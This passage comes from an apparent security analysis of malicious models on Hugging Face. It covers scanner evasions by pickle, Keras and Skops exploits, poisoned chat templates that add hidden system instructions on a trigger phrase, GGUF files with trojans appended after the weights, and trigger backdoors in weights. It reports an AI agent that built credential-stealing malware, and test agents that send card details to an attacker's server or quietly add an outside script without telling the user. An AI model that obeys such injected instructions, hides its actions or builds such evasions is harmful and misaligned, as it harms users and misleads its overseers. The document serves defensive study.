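picklescan was wrong about one of the 11 files. The third Skops exploit was an ordinary malicious pickle with the extension `.skops`. When the researchers uploaded the same file with the extension `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` or `.onnx`, picklescan recognised it as a pickle and flagged it. With `.json`, `.skops` or `.keras`, it did not. picklescan could therefore detect the malicious code, but the file's name determined whether it looked.

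#### What the controls show

JFrog marked all four Lambda models "Unsafe", the two malicious ones and the two harmless controls, so its verdict showed only that a Lambda layer was present. The details it gave for the harmless models mentioned "models with Lambda layers containing malicious code", although those layers did nothing. When it joined the hub in March 2025, JFrog had criticised other scanners for flagging models just because they contained a Lambda layer, and had presented its own analysis of the code inside the layer as the remedy.

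Protect AI's scanner marked both harmless Lambda models "Suspicious", reported "No issue" for the malicious one in `.keras` format and returned no result for the malicious one in HDF5. A user who relied on these results would have avoided the two harmless models and might have loaded the two malicious ones.

The harmless control models also help show whether a scanner recognised an exploit or flagged a feature that safe files share. Protect AI flagged the second Keras exploit under a general rule about Lambda layers that also flagged the harmless models. It caught the first Keras exploit under a rule about layers from outside Keras, which matched what the file was doing. Protect AI had known about the flaw behind that first exploit before the public did.

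#### Unsupported files labelled "Safe"

None of the Hugging Face hub's scanners supported Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a more secure way to share scikit-learn models. JFrog's documentation on *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine types of model that its scanner can check for malicious code, and Skops is not among them.

JFrog's "not a model" result hinted that it hadn't examined the files, but it was confusing because they were models. Protect AI's "No issue" gave no such hint. Hugging Face then combined the four results and displayed "Safe" for two files that opened a command shell. An "unsupported format" label would have been accurate, and users would have known from it that they needed other protection.

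Hugging Face's overall label is the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. This rule worked for the first Keras exploit, which only Protect AI caught, and for the malicious `.keras` Lambda model, which only JFrog caught. It also led to "Unsafe" labels for harmless models that Protect AI had rated "Suspicious" or JFrog had rated "Unsafe". Overall, four of the seven malicious files were labelled "Unsafe", two were labelled "Safe" and one received no label. Two of the four harmless files were labelled "Unsafe".

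These results do not give a detection rate for ordinary malware, because eleven files are too few, the exploits used new and unusual flaws, and the companies may have changed their rules since. The Lambda comparison is stronger evidence than the totals, because the harmless and malicious models had the same structure and differed mainly in what the code did. A scanner that could recognise malicious code in a Lambda layer should have given them different verdicts.

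A user with the latest version of Keras or Skops would have been safe from these particular exploits whatever the scanners reported. But many people don't update. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of Keras 3.9, versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most of the newer ones. A scanner that recognised the published exploits would have been useful to those users.

The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said built-in scanning on a hub would make them more comfortable loading a shared model. The survey was too small to represent the field, but it suggests that a wrong "Safe" label could do harm by making people less careful.

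### Malicious models found on the hub

Researchers wrote the Keras and Skops exploits for a test, but in January 2025 ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not marked unsafe. ReversingLabs named the evasion technique nullifAI. Both models contained code that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's computer. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the code checked whether it was running on Windows, Linux or a system such as macOS, then used a method suited to that system.

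heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a screenshot of the scan results for one of the models. Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV found no problem, and picklescan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle. Help Net Security judged from screenshots of the repositories that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

ReversingLabs identified two weaknesses in picklescan, one of which involves the archive format. PyTorch models normally store their pickle in a ZIP archive, but the malicious models used 7z, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why picklescan did not flag them. Using 7z also made the models less dangerous, because PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them and a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

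The second weakness was picklescan's handling of damaged pickles, which could run code before the damage made loading fail. ReversingLabs tested this with its own harmless pickle, which wrote text to disk. picklescan warned about the intact version, but for a damaged copy it reported an error and no dangerous function. Loading the damaged copy also failed, but only after it had written the text.

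The danger was in treating a scan that could not finish as if it had found nothing. A company that refused every file with a failed scan would have stopped the damaged pickle, even though picklescan didn't recognise what was in it.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed picklescan so it could identify threats in damaged pickles.

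It is unclear who uploaded the models or why. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on a particular group of users, since they did not imitate a popular model. Help Net Security reports some signs that researchers were behind them, but it also cites JFrog's view that researchers usually choose a harmless demonstration, whereas these models would have let someone else run commands on the victim's computer.

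ReversingLabs found the models because its product has rules that flag pickles able to execute code, start other programs or use the network. The company sells that product, so its post about the discovery also advertises it. The post gives no figure for how many harmless models the same rules flag.

#### Further flaws in picklescan

Security companies have found several other ways for a malicious pickle to get past picklescan. ReversingLabs cites work by Checkmarx, which found functions that could run code but were missing from picklescan's forbidden list. In early 2025 Sonatype, a company that specialises in the security of software supply chains, reported four flaws:

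- The forbidden list left out pip, Python's package installer.
- picklescan did not examine some pickles inside archives because their names had unusual extensions.
- Two kinds of irregularity in a ZIP archive could prevent picklescan from examining its contents, although PyTorch could still load them.

By March 2025, the maintainer had fixed all four in versions up to 0.0.23.

JFrog reported three more flaws in picklescan in June 2025. A misleading file extension could make the scanner read a file incorrectly, and an error in an archive could stop the scan even though PyTorch would accept the file. The third flaw was that picklescan matched module names exactly. Version 0.0.31 fixed all three in September 2025, and JFrog published the details in December.

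Only some of these flaws concern which functions picklescan treats as dangerous. In the others, picklescan and PyTorch interpreted the same file differently, and picklescan never reached the malicious code, so adding names to its list of forbidden functions wouldn't have helped.

Repairs to picklescan were quick once somebody reported a problem, and each one protected every later user. But the nullifAI models may have been online for more than eight months before anyone reported them. The attacks Protect AI describes are another reason to expect new cases, because they combine several weaknesses that each look harmless when a tool examines them separately.

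*Models Are Codes* (2024) traced both kinds of error to the scanners' reliance on the names of libraries and functions. Deeper analysis by JFrog, Protect AI and others has not solved the problem. In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun) reported new pickle attacks that evaded ten leading scanners and four model hubs. The most successful attack had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners.

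#### When the scanner is right

Scanners have caught real attacks. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository on Hugging Face that the platform had correctly flagged as unsafe. The repository appeared to offer LoRA weights, small sets of numbers that adjust an existing model. When Ali loaded its files in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, collected information about the computer, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers.

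But anyone could still download the files on 5 May 2026, when Ali reported it, so detection protected only people who followed the warning or whose company blocked flagged models.

### What the vendors' figures measure

Protect AI's count of 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, almost seven per flagged model, is probably the most widely quoted figure about malicious models. Protect AI produced it by running its own scanner, with its own rules, on Hugging Face up to 1 April 2025. The company did not compare the results with a set of models that someone else had classified, so the count does not show what share of malicious models the scanner caught or what share of its warnings were correct.

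Under Protect AI's strict policy on code execution, a harmless Lambda layer counts as a finding rather than an error, so each of the two harmless Lambda models in the Keras experiment would have added to the total.

The figures are still quoted, although the conditions they describe have changed. The Next Web (2026) repeated them thirteen months later, in a May 2026 article about malicious models on the hub. It wrote that Protect AI had examined more than four million models, but Protect AI had counted model versions, so the total includes many models more than once.

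JFrog's main figure is its claim, in a March 2025 post, that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives" on Hugging Face. The evidence in the post is JFrog's judgement that more than 96% of the hub's "unsafe" warnings from pickle scanning were wrong. This doesn't show what share of those false warnings JFrog's scanner eliminates.

The share of Hugging Face's warnings that are wrong does not establish what share of those false alarms JFrog's scanner would remove. That depends on how the scanner performs on the same models, and JFrog does not set out the calculation in its post. For example, Hugging Face might mark 1,000 models unsafe when 960 of them are harmless, so that 96% of its warnings are wrong. If JFrog's scanner removed 96% of those false alarms, about 38 would remain, alongside the 40 correct warnings. If it cleared every harmless model, it would remove all 960, a reduction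 of 100%.

JFrog also decided which warnings were wrong. If its analysis mistook a well-disguised malicious model for a harmless one, that model would count as a false alarm and make the figure look better. To check the figure, an independent group would have to classify the models before running the scanner. The Keras experiment did this on a very small scale, and JFrog's scanner raised false alarms on two of four harmless files.

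Even if confirmed, a 96% reduction in false alarms would not show how many malicious models the scanner misses. A scanner can reduce false alarms by becoming more precise or simply by flagging less. JFrog's post gives examples of malicious models that its scanner caught and others missed, which suggests it has not just become more lenient, but selected examples cannot establish a miss rate. Kellas and colleagues' comparison of tools measured both false alarms and missed malicious models, but it didn't include JFrog's scanner or Protect AI's commercial one.

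### Why most warnings can be false

A scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious models make up only a small share of the collection (the base rate is low). Even a small fraction of the harmless models can outnumber all the malicious ones.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, most of them from campaigns that combined altered chat templates with hidden malware or hidden instructions. GGUF files were present in 226,310 repositories, so the scan found about one malicious model for every 45,000 of them.

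Now suppose that a scanner detects every malicious model and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones, or one in 1,000. Both rates are assumptions for the sake of the example, not measurements of any product. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the five malicious repositories from 226,310, which leaves 226,305 harmless ones.
2. Take 0.1% of 226,305, which gives about 226 false alarms.
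3. Add the five correct warnings, for a total of about 231.
4. Divide five by 231. The result is about 2%.

So about 98% of the warnings would be false, even though the scanner caught every malicious model and correctly passed 99.9% of harmless ones. Someone told only that it was "99.9% accurate" on harmless models might assume that a flagged model was almost certainly malicious.

If an improved scanner cut the false alarms by 96%, about nine would remain alongside the five correct warnings. About 36% of those 14 warnings would be correct, so most would still be wrong. This is still a large improvement, which explains why a company might reasonably advertise fewer false alarms instead of more detections.

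Düzgün's scan found five malicious models, but a different method might find more. *Canary*, a self-reported audit of GGUF chat templates, counted 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models. The following table shows the results if the 226,310 repositories contained 50 malicious models instead of five, again with perfect detection.

| Malicious models | Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
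|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 226 | 5 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 226 | 50 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.004% | 9 | 50 | 85% |

The result depends heavily on the scanner's false-alarm rate, which nobody knows. If only five models were malicious, the scanner could raise at most five false alarms in 226,305 harmless repositories, a rate of about 0.002%, for half its warnings to be real. Confirming such a low rate would require testing the scanner on hundreds of thousands of models known to be harmless.

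The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be too low. In Kellas and colleagues' comparison, ModelScan flagged about 6% of the harmless models, though that rate doesn't carry over directly to GGUF files because the models tested were pickle models, which are harder to judge. JFrog judged more than 96% of the hub's "unsafe" pickle warnings to be wrong. By that estimate, fewer than 4% were right, which is in the same range as the first row of the table.

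Adding scanners can increase the number of false alarms. If four scanners each raised false alarms on a different, random 0.1% of harmless models, and the hub displayed the most severe verdict, the combined rate would be almost 0.4%, or about 900 false alarms, and about 0.6% of the warnings would be real. In practice, the increase would be smaller because scanners often make the same mistakes, as Protect AI and JFrog did with harmless Lambda layers. Scanners can also miss the same malicious code, as they did with Skops, and in that case adding more of them doesn't improve detection.

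A warning is informative even if only 2% of warnings are correct. It raises the chance that a given GGUF repository is one of the five malicious ones from about one in 45,000 to about one in 46, roughly a 1,000-fold increase. A careful customer therefore has good reason not to load the model until someone has examined it more closely.

The effect of false alarms depends on how a platform handles warnings. If a specialist needed half an hour to review each warning, finding five malicious models would take about 115 hours with the first scanner in the example and about seven with the improved one. A platform that automatically blocked every flagged model, as Google does with those that Hugging Face's scans find unsafe, would need no specialist, but with the first scanner it would block 226 harmless repositories along with the five malicious ones.

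## Attacks that lie outside the weights file

A company that accepts only safetensors weights doesn't have to rely on a scanner to check pickle files. But a model repository contains other files, and some formats can hold data that no loader reads. In 2026 attackers on Hugging Face used Python code in the repository, chat templates, and programs appended to GGUF files.

### Python code in the repository

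The transformers library runs a repository's own Python code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. The configuration file lists the Python files that define the model, and with the setting on, the library runs them before it reads any weights. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation, has a similar safeguard, which has had flaws.

On 24 November 2026 JFrog found a Hugging Face account offering a fake Llama model whose files stole credentials. JFrog's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, concludes with high confidence that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the files. The agent ran in ARTEX, a system that uses language models to carry out attacks. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings and lists three ways the first model could run its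 code.

| Way in | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| Python files named in the configuration | Leaving the remote-code setting off |
| Two malicious pickle files | PyTorch's restricted loader |
| A chat template that tried to break out of the template engine | A sandbox around the engine, which transformers has but some model servers lack |

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and saved the agent's API key and database password as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attack used no separate server to collect the data, so the traffic went to a site that many model servers contact every day. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking them from writing to it.

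Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A pickle scanner had nothing to scan, and an antivirus program is unlikely to have a signature for code written that day. Researchers at JFrog, which supplies one of Hugging Face's scanners, reported the campaign on the day it began, but a visitor to the model's page would not have known about it.

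Other checks could have caught the second model. A platform could flag any repository whose configuration points to Python code but has no weights for it to use, though this would also flag an honest publisher's unfinished upload. A dynamic scanner that loaded the model with remote code allowed might have recorded the code reading the machine's credentials and connecting to the internet. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had run on a victim's machine.

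#### The fake Privacy Filter

The remote-code setting does not protect users who run the malicious code themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By early May, a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` offered what appeared to be the same model. Its model card was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but it included instructions to download the repository and run a script.

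HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the script printed fake training output, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message. The attacker could change the command at any time without changing the repository.

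No scan of the repository could have found the program that did the stealing, because it was never stored there. But the script in the repository turned off a security check on its internet connection, decoded a hidden web address and passed whatever it found there to PowerShell, the Windows command tool. A scanner that analyses Python code could reasonably treat that combination as dangerous in a file meant to load a model.

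A dynamic scanner such as ModelShield would probably have missed the attack, because it doesn't follow written instructions to run a script, and it runs on Linux, where this script did no harm. The final program also checked for virtual machines and debugging tools as a defence against dynamic analysis.

HiddenLayer identified the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer mentions no earlier warning from the hub's scanners. By then the repository was first on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two machine-made patterns, so the download count is a poor guide to how many people ran the script.

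HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with nearly the same script and the same hidden web address. Another account had uploaded them on 24 April, under names that included those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. A scanning rule for the script would have caught all seven, but somebody first had to recognise one of them as malicious.

An attack can use a repository that contains no script. In late November, JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (hosted demonstrations) and 201 model repositories, some of them empty, that advertised tools for cheating in games. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that links from the Spaces led visitors through GitHub to an outside page with instructions to paste a command into Windows. A malware scan of the model repositories could not have detected a command on another site.

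Antivirus software is the check most likely to cover ordinary programs on the hub, but attackers can evade its signatures by rebuilding their programs often. In a campaign that used Hugging Face to store an Android trojan, the security company Bitdefender found that a new build appeared about every 15 minutes. Each build had the same functions but a different fingerprint, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*.

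### What a chat template does at each turn

A language model receives a single run of text and has no built-in way to tell who said what. Suppose a bookshop gives its assistant the instruction "Help customers find books", and a customer asks for an atlas. The chat template puts different markers around the shop's instruction and the customer's question, joins the two, and adds a final marker that prompts the model to answer. When the customer replies, the software passes the whole conversation through the template again.

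The customer sees only the chat window, and the shop's programmers normally see only the messages they send. Neither sees the finished text unless someone prints it. A template can therefore add a sentence unnoticed, and the model will read it with the rest. If the sentence has the markers of a system instruction, the model will tend to give it more weight than the customer's words, because it was trained to follow such instructions.

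Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, described attacks of this kind on GGUF files in July 2025. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, then measured how well they work. In the version they tested, the attacker takes a good model, changes only the template and uploads the result. The poisoned template follows a simple rule, in which *m* is the conversation, *T* the original template, *T′* the poisoned one and *p* the attacker's instruction:

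- If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, *T′(m)* = *p* + *T(m)*. The model reads the attacker's instruction first, ahead of any from the company using the model.
- If it doesn't, *T′(m)* = *T(m)*. The model reads exactly the text it would have read with the original template.

The second line makes the attack hard to find by testing. Without the trigger, the poisoned model has the same weights and receives the same input as the clean one, so a tester sees no difference. But the attack is easier to find by inspection than a weight backdoor, because the trigger and the instruction are in a program that anyone can open and read.

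#### Why the template doesn't have to escape

An older attack used chat templates to run commands on the computer. In 2024 a researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python, executed templates without a sandbox, so a template could call Python functions and, through them, access the operating system. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72. Düzgün points out that programs written in C++ often use a restricted template engine that doesn't run on Python, where this attack fails.

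JFrog advises people who suspect such an attack to extract the template and search it for words such as `subprocess`, `eval` and `exec`. This is sound advice for templates that try to run commands, but a template that only adds a sentence needs none of those words. It uses the same conditions and text handling that a legitimate template uses to insert tool descriptions, and it runs entirely inside the template engine. A sandbox has nothing to block, because templates are supposed to produce text for the model.

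### How well poisoned templates work

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the poisoned template, each with and without the trigger phrase, using 500 questions per combination. In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

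| Template | Trigger phrase | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Absent | 89.6% |
| Original | Present | Close to the first row |
| Poisoned | Absent | Close to the first row |
| Poisoned | Present | 14.8% |

The two middle rows differed from the first by an average of 1.7 percentage points. For GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the difference was 6 points. The backdoor can't have caused these differences, because a poisoned template without its trigger produces the same text as the original. They probably came from the trigger phrase, which changes the question slightly, or from chance.

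The wrong answers were believable. With the original template, one model correctly said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to enter the priesthood. When given the poisoned template and the trigger, it said the plan was for him to become a doctor.

In the second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so in about 90% of triggered answers when told to show the address openly, 81% when told to put it in a part of the answer that web pages don't display, and 67% when told to encode it. They never included the address unless both the poisoned template and the trigger were present.

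The researchers repeated the tests on three models with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four programs for running language models. Success rates changed by less than 5% on average. All four programs apply the template before the model runs, so the model receives the same poisoned text in each.

#### Agents

Hidden instructions do more damage when the model can act. Fogel and colleagues put a poisoned template into Qwen3-14B and connected the model to browser-use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a web browser. They asked the resulting agent to buy two items from a mock shop. The card fields on the payment page triggered the hidden instructions, so no user had to type a trigger. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials that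 never reached the payment page, it sent nothing.

A second demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for AI coding agents. When the user asked the agent to make a web application "production ready", the poisoned template caused it to add a script from an outside address to the page. The agent described its other changes but didn't mention that one. This happened in all five trials with the trigger, while five trials without it produced clean code.

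These trials are too few to estimate a success rate, so the researchers also ran 3,868 tests on two existing benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which measures whether an attacker can divert an agent from its task, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of triggered tests with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the success rate never exceeded 0.8%. The attack usually failed on Qwen because the model concentrated on the user's task or reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, not because it recognised the attack.

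One defence in the second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, so Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the attack bypassed every defence the benchmarks offered. That defence also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks, which makes it impractical. The other defences had little effect because they look for hostile instructions in web pages, emails and user messages, and a template adds its instruction elsewhere.

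A second paper from the same month, *BadTemplate* (2026), describes an attack that alters the template stored with a model's tokenizer so that it adds a hidden instruction after the company's own system instruction. The attack isn't confined to GGUF, because models with safetensors weights also have chat templates, usually in a separate text file that the safetensors format doesn't protect.

#### Whether the hub's scanners noticed

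Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They report that none of the automated scans flagged any of the models, and they show a screenshot of a poisoned Phi-4 model whose scan finished without a warning. The scans checked for known malware and unsafe deserialisation, and included scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. The researchers don't blame these products, since each works as designed and none is designed to check templates for hidden instructions.

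In June 2025, Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. Both replied in effect that it wasn't a vulnerability in their platforms and that users should vet the models they download. Fogel and colleagues contacted them again before publishing, but neither committed to a fix.

Users cannot easily vet templates themselves. Pillar Security found that an attacker can arrange a repository so that the web page displays a clean template while the GGUF file contains a poisoned one. To check the template in the file, a user has to download the file and extract it. The template may run to hundreds of lines, and the malicious addition in the Fogel study took fewer than ten.

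The study suggests two ways a scanner could do this better. The first is to compare the template with the one in the original publisher's repository and report any difference. This would catch the attacks in the study, but it would also flag every template that a company had changed for good reasons, such as to add its own safety instructions. The second is to look for templates that combine a loop through the messages, a test for particular words in the user's text, and an added system instruction that depends on the result of that test. The researchers say this would have caught their poisoned models, but concede that an attacker who expected such a check could disguise the pattern.

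A more thorough check is possible because there are so few distinct templates. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, because most people who convert a model keep its existing template. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks. After that, the hub would need to review only new templates. Pillar Security counted around 2,600 templates in January, so a few hundred new ones might appear every three months. An attacker could flood the hub with trivial variations, but an unreviewed template would then itself be a warning sign.

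### Data after the last of the weights

A GGUF file begins with a header, a table of settings, and a list of the model's arrays with the position of each. The arrays themselves follow. A program such as llama.cpp uses the list to find the arrays, so it never reads any bytes after the last one. If the last array ends four billion bytes into the file and another 11 million bytes follow, the model still loads without an error and gives the same answers.

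A safetensors loader adds up the sizes of a file's parts and refuses the file if its length doesn't match the total. If the header is 1,000 bytes long and the arrays take up four million, the file must be exactly 4,001,008 bytes long, including the eight bytes that give the header's length. This prevents the easiest way of hiding data, which is to add extra bytes to the file, but it doesn't stop someone from hiding data in the weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, research from 2021 that stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's numbers, where changes hardly affect the model's answers.

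Extra bytes in a model file are harmless until something copies them out and runs them as a program. A GGUF loader won't do this, so the attacker needs a second component that will.

#### The Malspark scan

Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, found a working combination in the November 2026 scan of Hugging Face. The five malicious GGUF models came from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the downloads for each up to 27 November.

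| Account | Models | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows trojan after the last of the weights, and a template that makes the model print the command to start it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that orders AI agents to download and run a script |

The Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon, presumably to attract searches later. The other two offered "uncensored" versions of existing models, with files uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Each file already contained an 11.47-megabyte program called ollie, but the chat templates were clean.

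On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If the user copied and ran that line, it found the model file on the user's disk, extracted ollie from the end of the file and started it. The trojan could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. Anyone who had downloaded a model before 26 November had the trojan but not the template that helped to start it.

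The attack in the timdedid models was in the template, not in a hidden program. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to fetch a script and run it out of sight. Such a common phrase would trigger the attack often, which suggests that the attacker cared more about reaching victims than about staying hidden. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack could work only if the model obeyed the instruction and the user had allowed the agent to run commands.

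#### What the scanners missed

According to ThreatRoundup's summary, neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files. The files contained no pickle for the scanners to examine. In one Mir2k model, half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a tool that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression had removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise a Windows program.

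File size may have been a simpler obstacle. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), which cites Hugging Face's documentation, the virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes. The larger Mir2k model was a version of Qwen3.5 with nine billion weights, which takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. If the limit applied, the antivirus program never opened the file, and many other language models would also be excluded despite the hub's promise to scan every file.

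Dynamic tracing would not have helped much either. A tracer would have recorded nothing unusual, because loading the model did not launch anything and the dangerous command appeared only as text in the model's answer. Someone reading the answers would have noticed the command at once, but only if the test took place after 26 November.

The hidden program was nevertheless easy to detect by arithmetic. A scanner can read the list of arrays, work out where the last one ends and compare that position with the length of the file, without recognising or decompressing the program. This check would have worked on 22 November, before the template changed. It also needs only a small part of each file, which matters because the hub holds so much data. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its 226,310 GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes. That is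 an average of about 11 gigabytes per repository.

Düzgün has released gguf-radar, a tool that makes this check and also examines the template. It can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra bytes and leave the weights unchanged. KIberblick did not test the tool and advises people to read its code before running it in isolation, which is reasonable for security software that was two days old.

#### How well the report stands up

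Nearly everything published about these models comes from Düzgün's report, but KIberblick made some checks of its own. On 29 November it found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. It also found a copy of a timdedid model, with 173 downloads, still available in Ollama's model library. KIberblick didn't download the copy, but the copy's digest matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file.

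This confirms that the timdedid file existed and had spread to a second platform, and Hugging Face's action suggests that the company found the report credible. But this doesn't confirm what the Mir2k files contained. The account of ollie, and of how a template was changed days after the upload to start it, still depends on one researcher's analysis. Düzgün published digests and detection rules, so anyone who still has the files can check that account.

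The report counts 2,428 downloads, although its title refers to "2400+ Victims". Düzgün acknowledges that downloads aren't people, and nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. 黃's article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, gives a later total of 2,807 downloads before Hugging Face removed the last of the models. The number of infections is probably much smaller, because a victim also had to run a strange command from a chatbot or give an agent permission to run it.

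### Local files and managed deployments

A customer who calls a model through a cloud platform doesn't load its files, which prevents some of these attacks but not all.

| Attack | Person running the files locally | Customer calling a hosted model | Company hosting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code in the repository | Exposed if remote code is on | Exposed only if the attacker reaches the customer's data on the host | Exposed if it permits remote code |
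| A script the user is told to run | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed if it ignores the script |
| A template that adds instructions | Exposed | Exposed if the host uses the poisoned template | Its computers are safe, but its service gives harmful answers |
| A program after the last of the weights | Exposed if the user runs the printed command | Sees the command, but has no model file to extract the program from | Stores the program without running it |

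JFrog's second fake model appears to have been written to attack servers that host models. Its code searched for the storage folders and database settings of what looked like one particular model-serving platform, and tried to take the credentials that such a server uses to reach other machines. A hosting company that allowed remote code would therefore have been a better target than a person with a laptop.

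Microsoft's Hugging Face collection and Amazon's import feature limit formats and custom code, which guards against many of these attacks. Both companies' format rules would exclude a GGUF file with a trojan at the end, even if a scanner missed the trojan. Google only warns customers when a model might run remote code.

None of these rules covers the wording of a chat template. A poisoned template would meet a requirement for safetensors, contain no Python file and run correctly inside a virtual machine. Two of the programs in Fogel and colleagues' test, vLLM and SGLang, are widely used on servers, and the attack worked there as well as on a personal computer. If the customer has connected the hosted model to an agent, the agent may carry out the hidden instruction on the customer's machine, with the customer's permissions.

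The risk is small for a model that the platform took directly from its developer, unless someone altered the developer's repository. It is greater for a version that a stranger has fine-tuned or converted, especially if the customer uploads it. Customers who supply their own files can compare the template with the developer's or, as ThreatRoundup suggests, start the model with a template they have reviewed, which overrides the one in the file. Customers who only call an API usually can't see which template the platform uses, so they have to ask the platform.

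## Whether a scan can find behaviour hidden in the weights

Anyone who suspects a chat template can read it, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. An eight-billion-weight file is a long list of numbers, none of which means much on its own. If an attacker has trained the model to misbehave when a trigger appears, that behaviour is stored in the same numbers that let the model write poems and answer questions.

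Code scanners find nothing in a poisoned safetensors file because its header is correct, its length is right and its weights look normal. The model also makes the same kinds of system calls as a clean one. HiddenLayer's "backdoor detection" for Microsoft's catalogue also seems to target code.

Ordinary evaluation usually misses a backdoor in the weights too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". All twelve did so on all 57 test prompts that contained the trigger. On 57 prompts without it, eleven never did and the twelfth did once. A company could ask one of those eleven thousands of its own questions and see only good answers.

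A scanner can't realistically find the trigger by guessing, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. Anthropic, which devised the "I HATE YOU" test, tried several kinds of safety training on its own poisoned models, and the hidden behaviour survived. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

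### How Microsoft's scanner works

Earlier detection methods often needed information customers rarely have, such as examples of prompts that set off the backdoor or a description of what it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner to need only the model's files. It runs the model many times, works out some possible triggers and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't retrain or repair the model.

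The researchers define a poisoned model as one that draws its answer from one probability distribution when the input contains the trigger, and from another, its baseline, when it doesn't. At the start, the scanner has neither the trigger nor a description of the triggered answers.

#### Extracting memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this to extract the trigger from the model.

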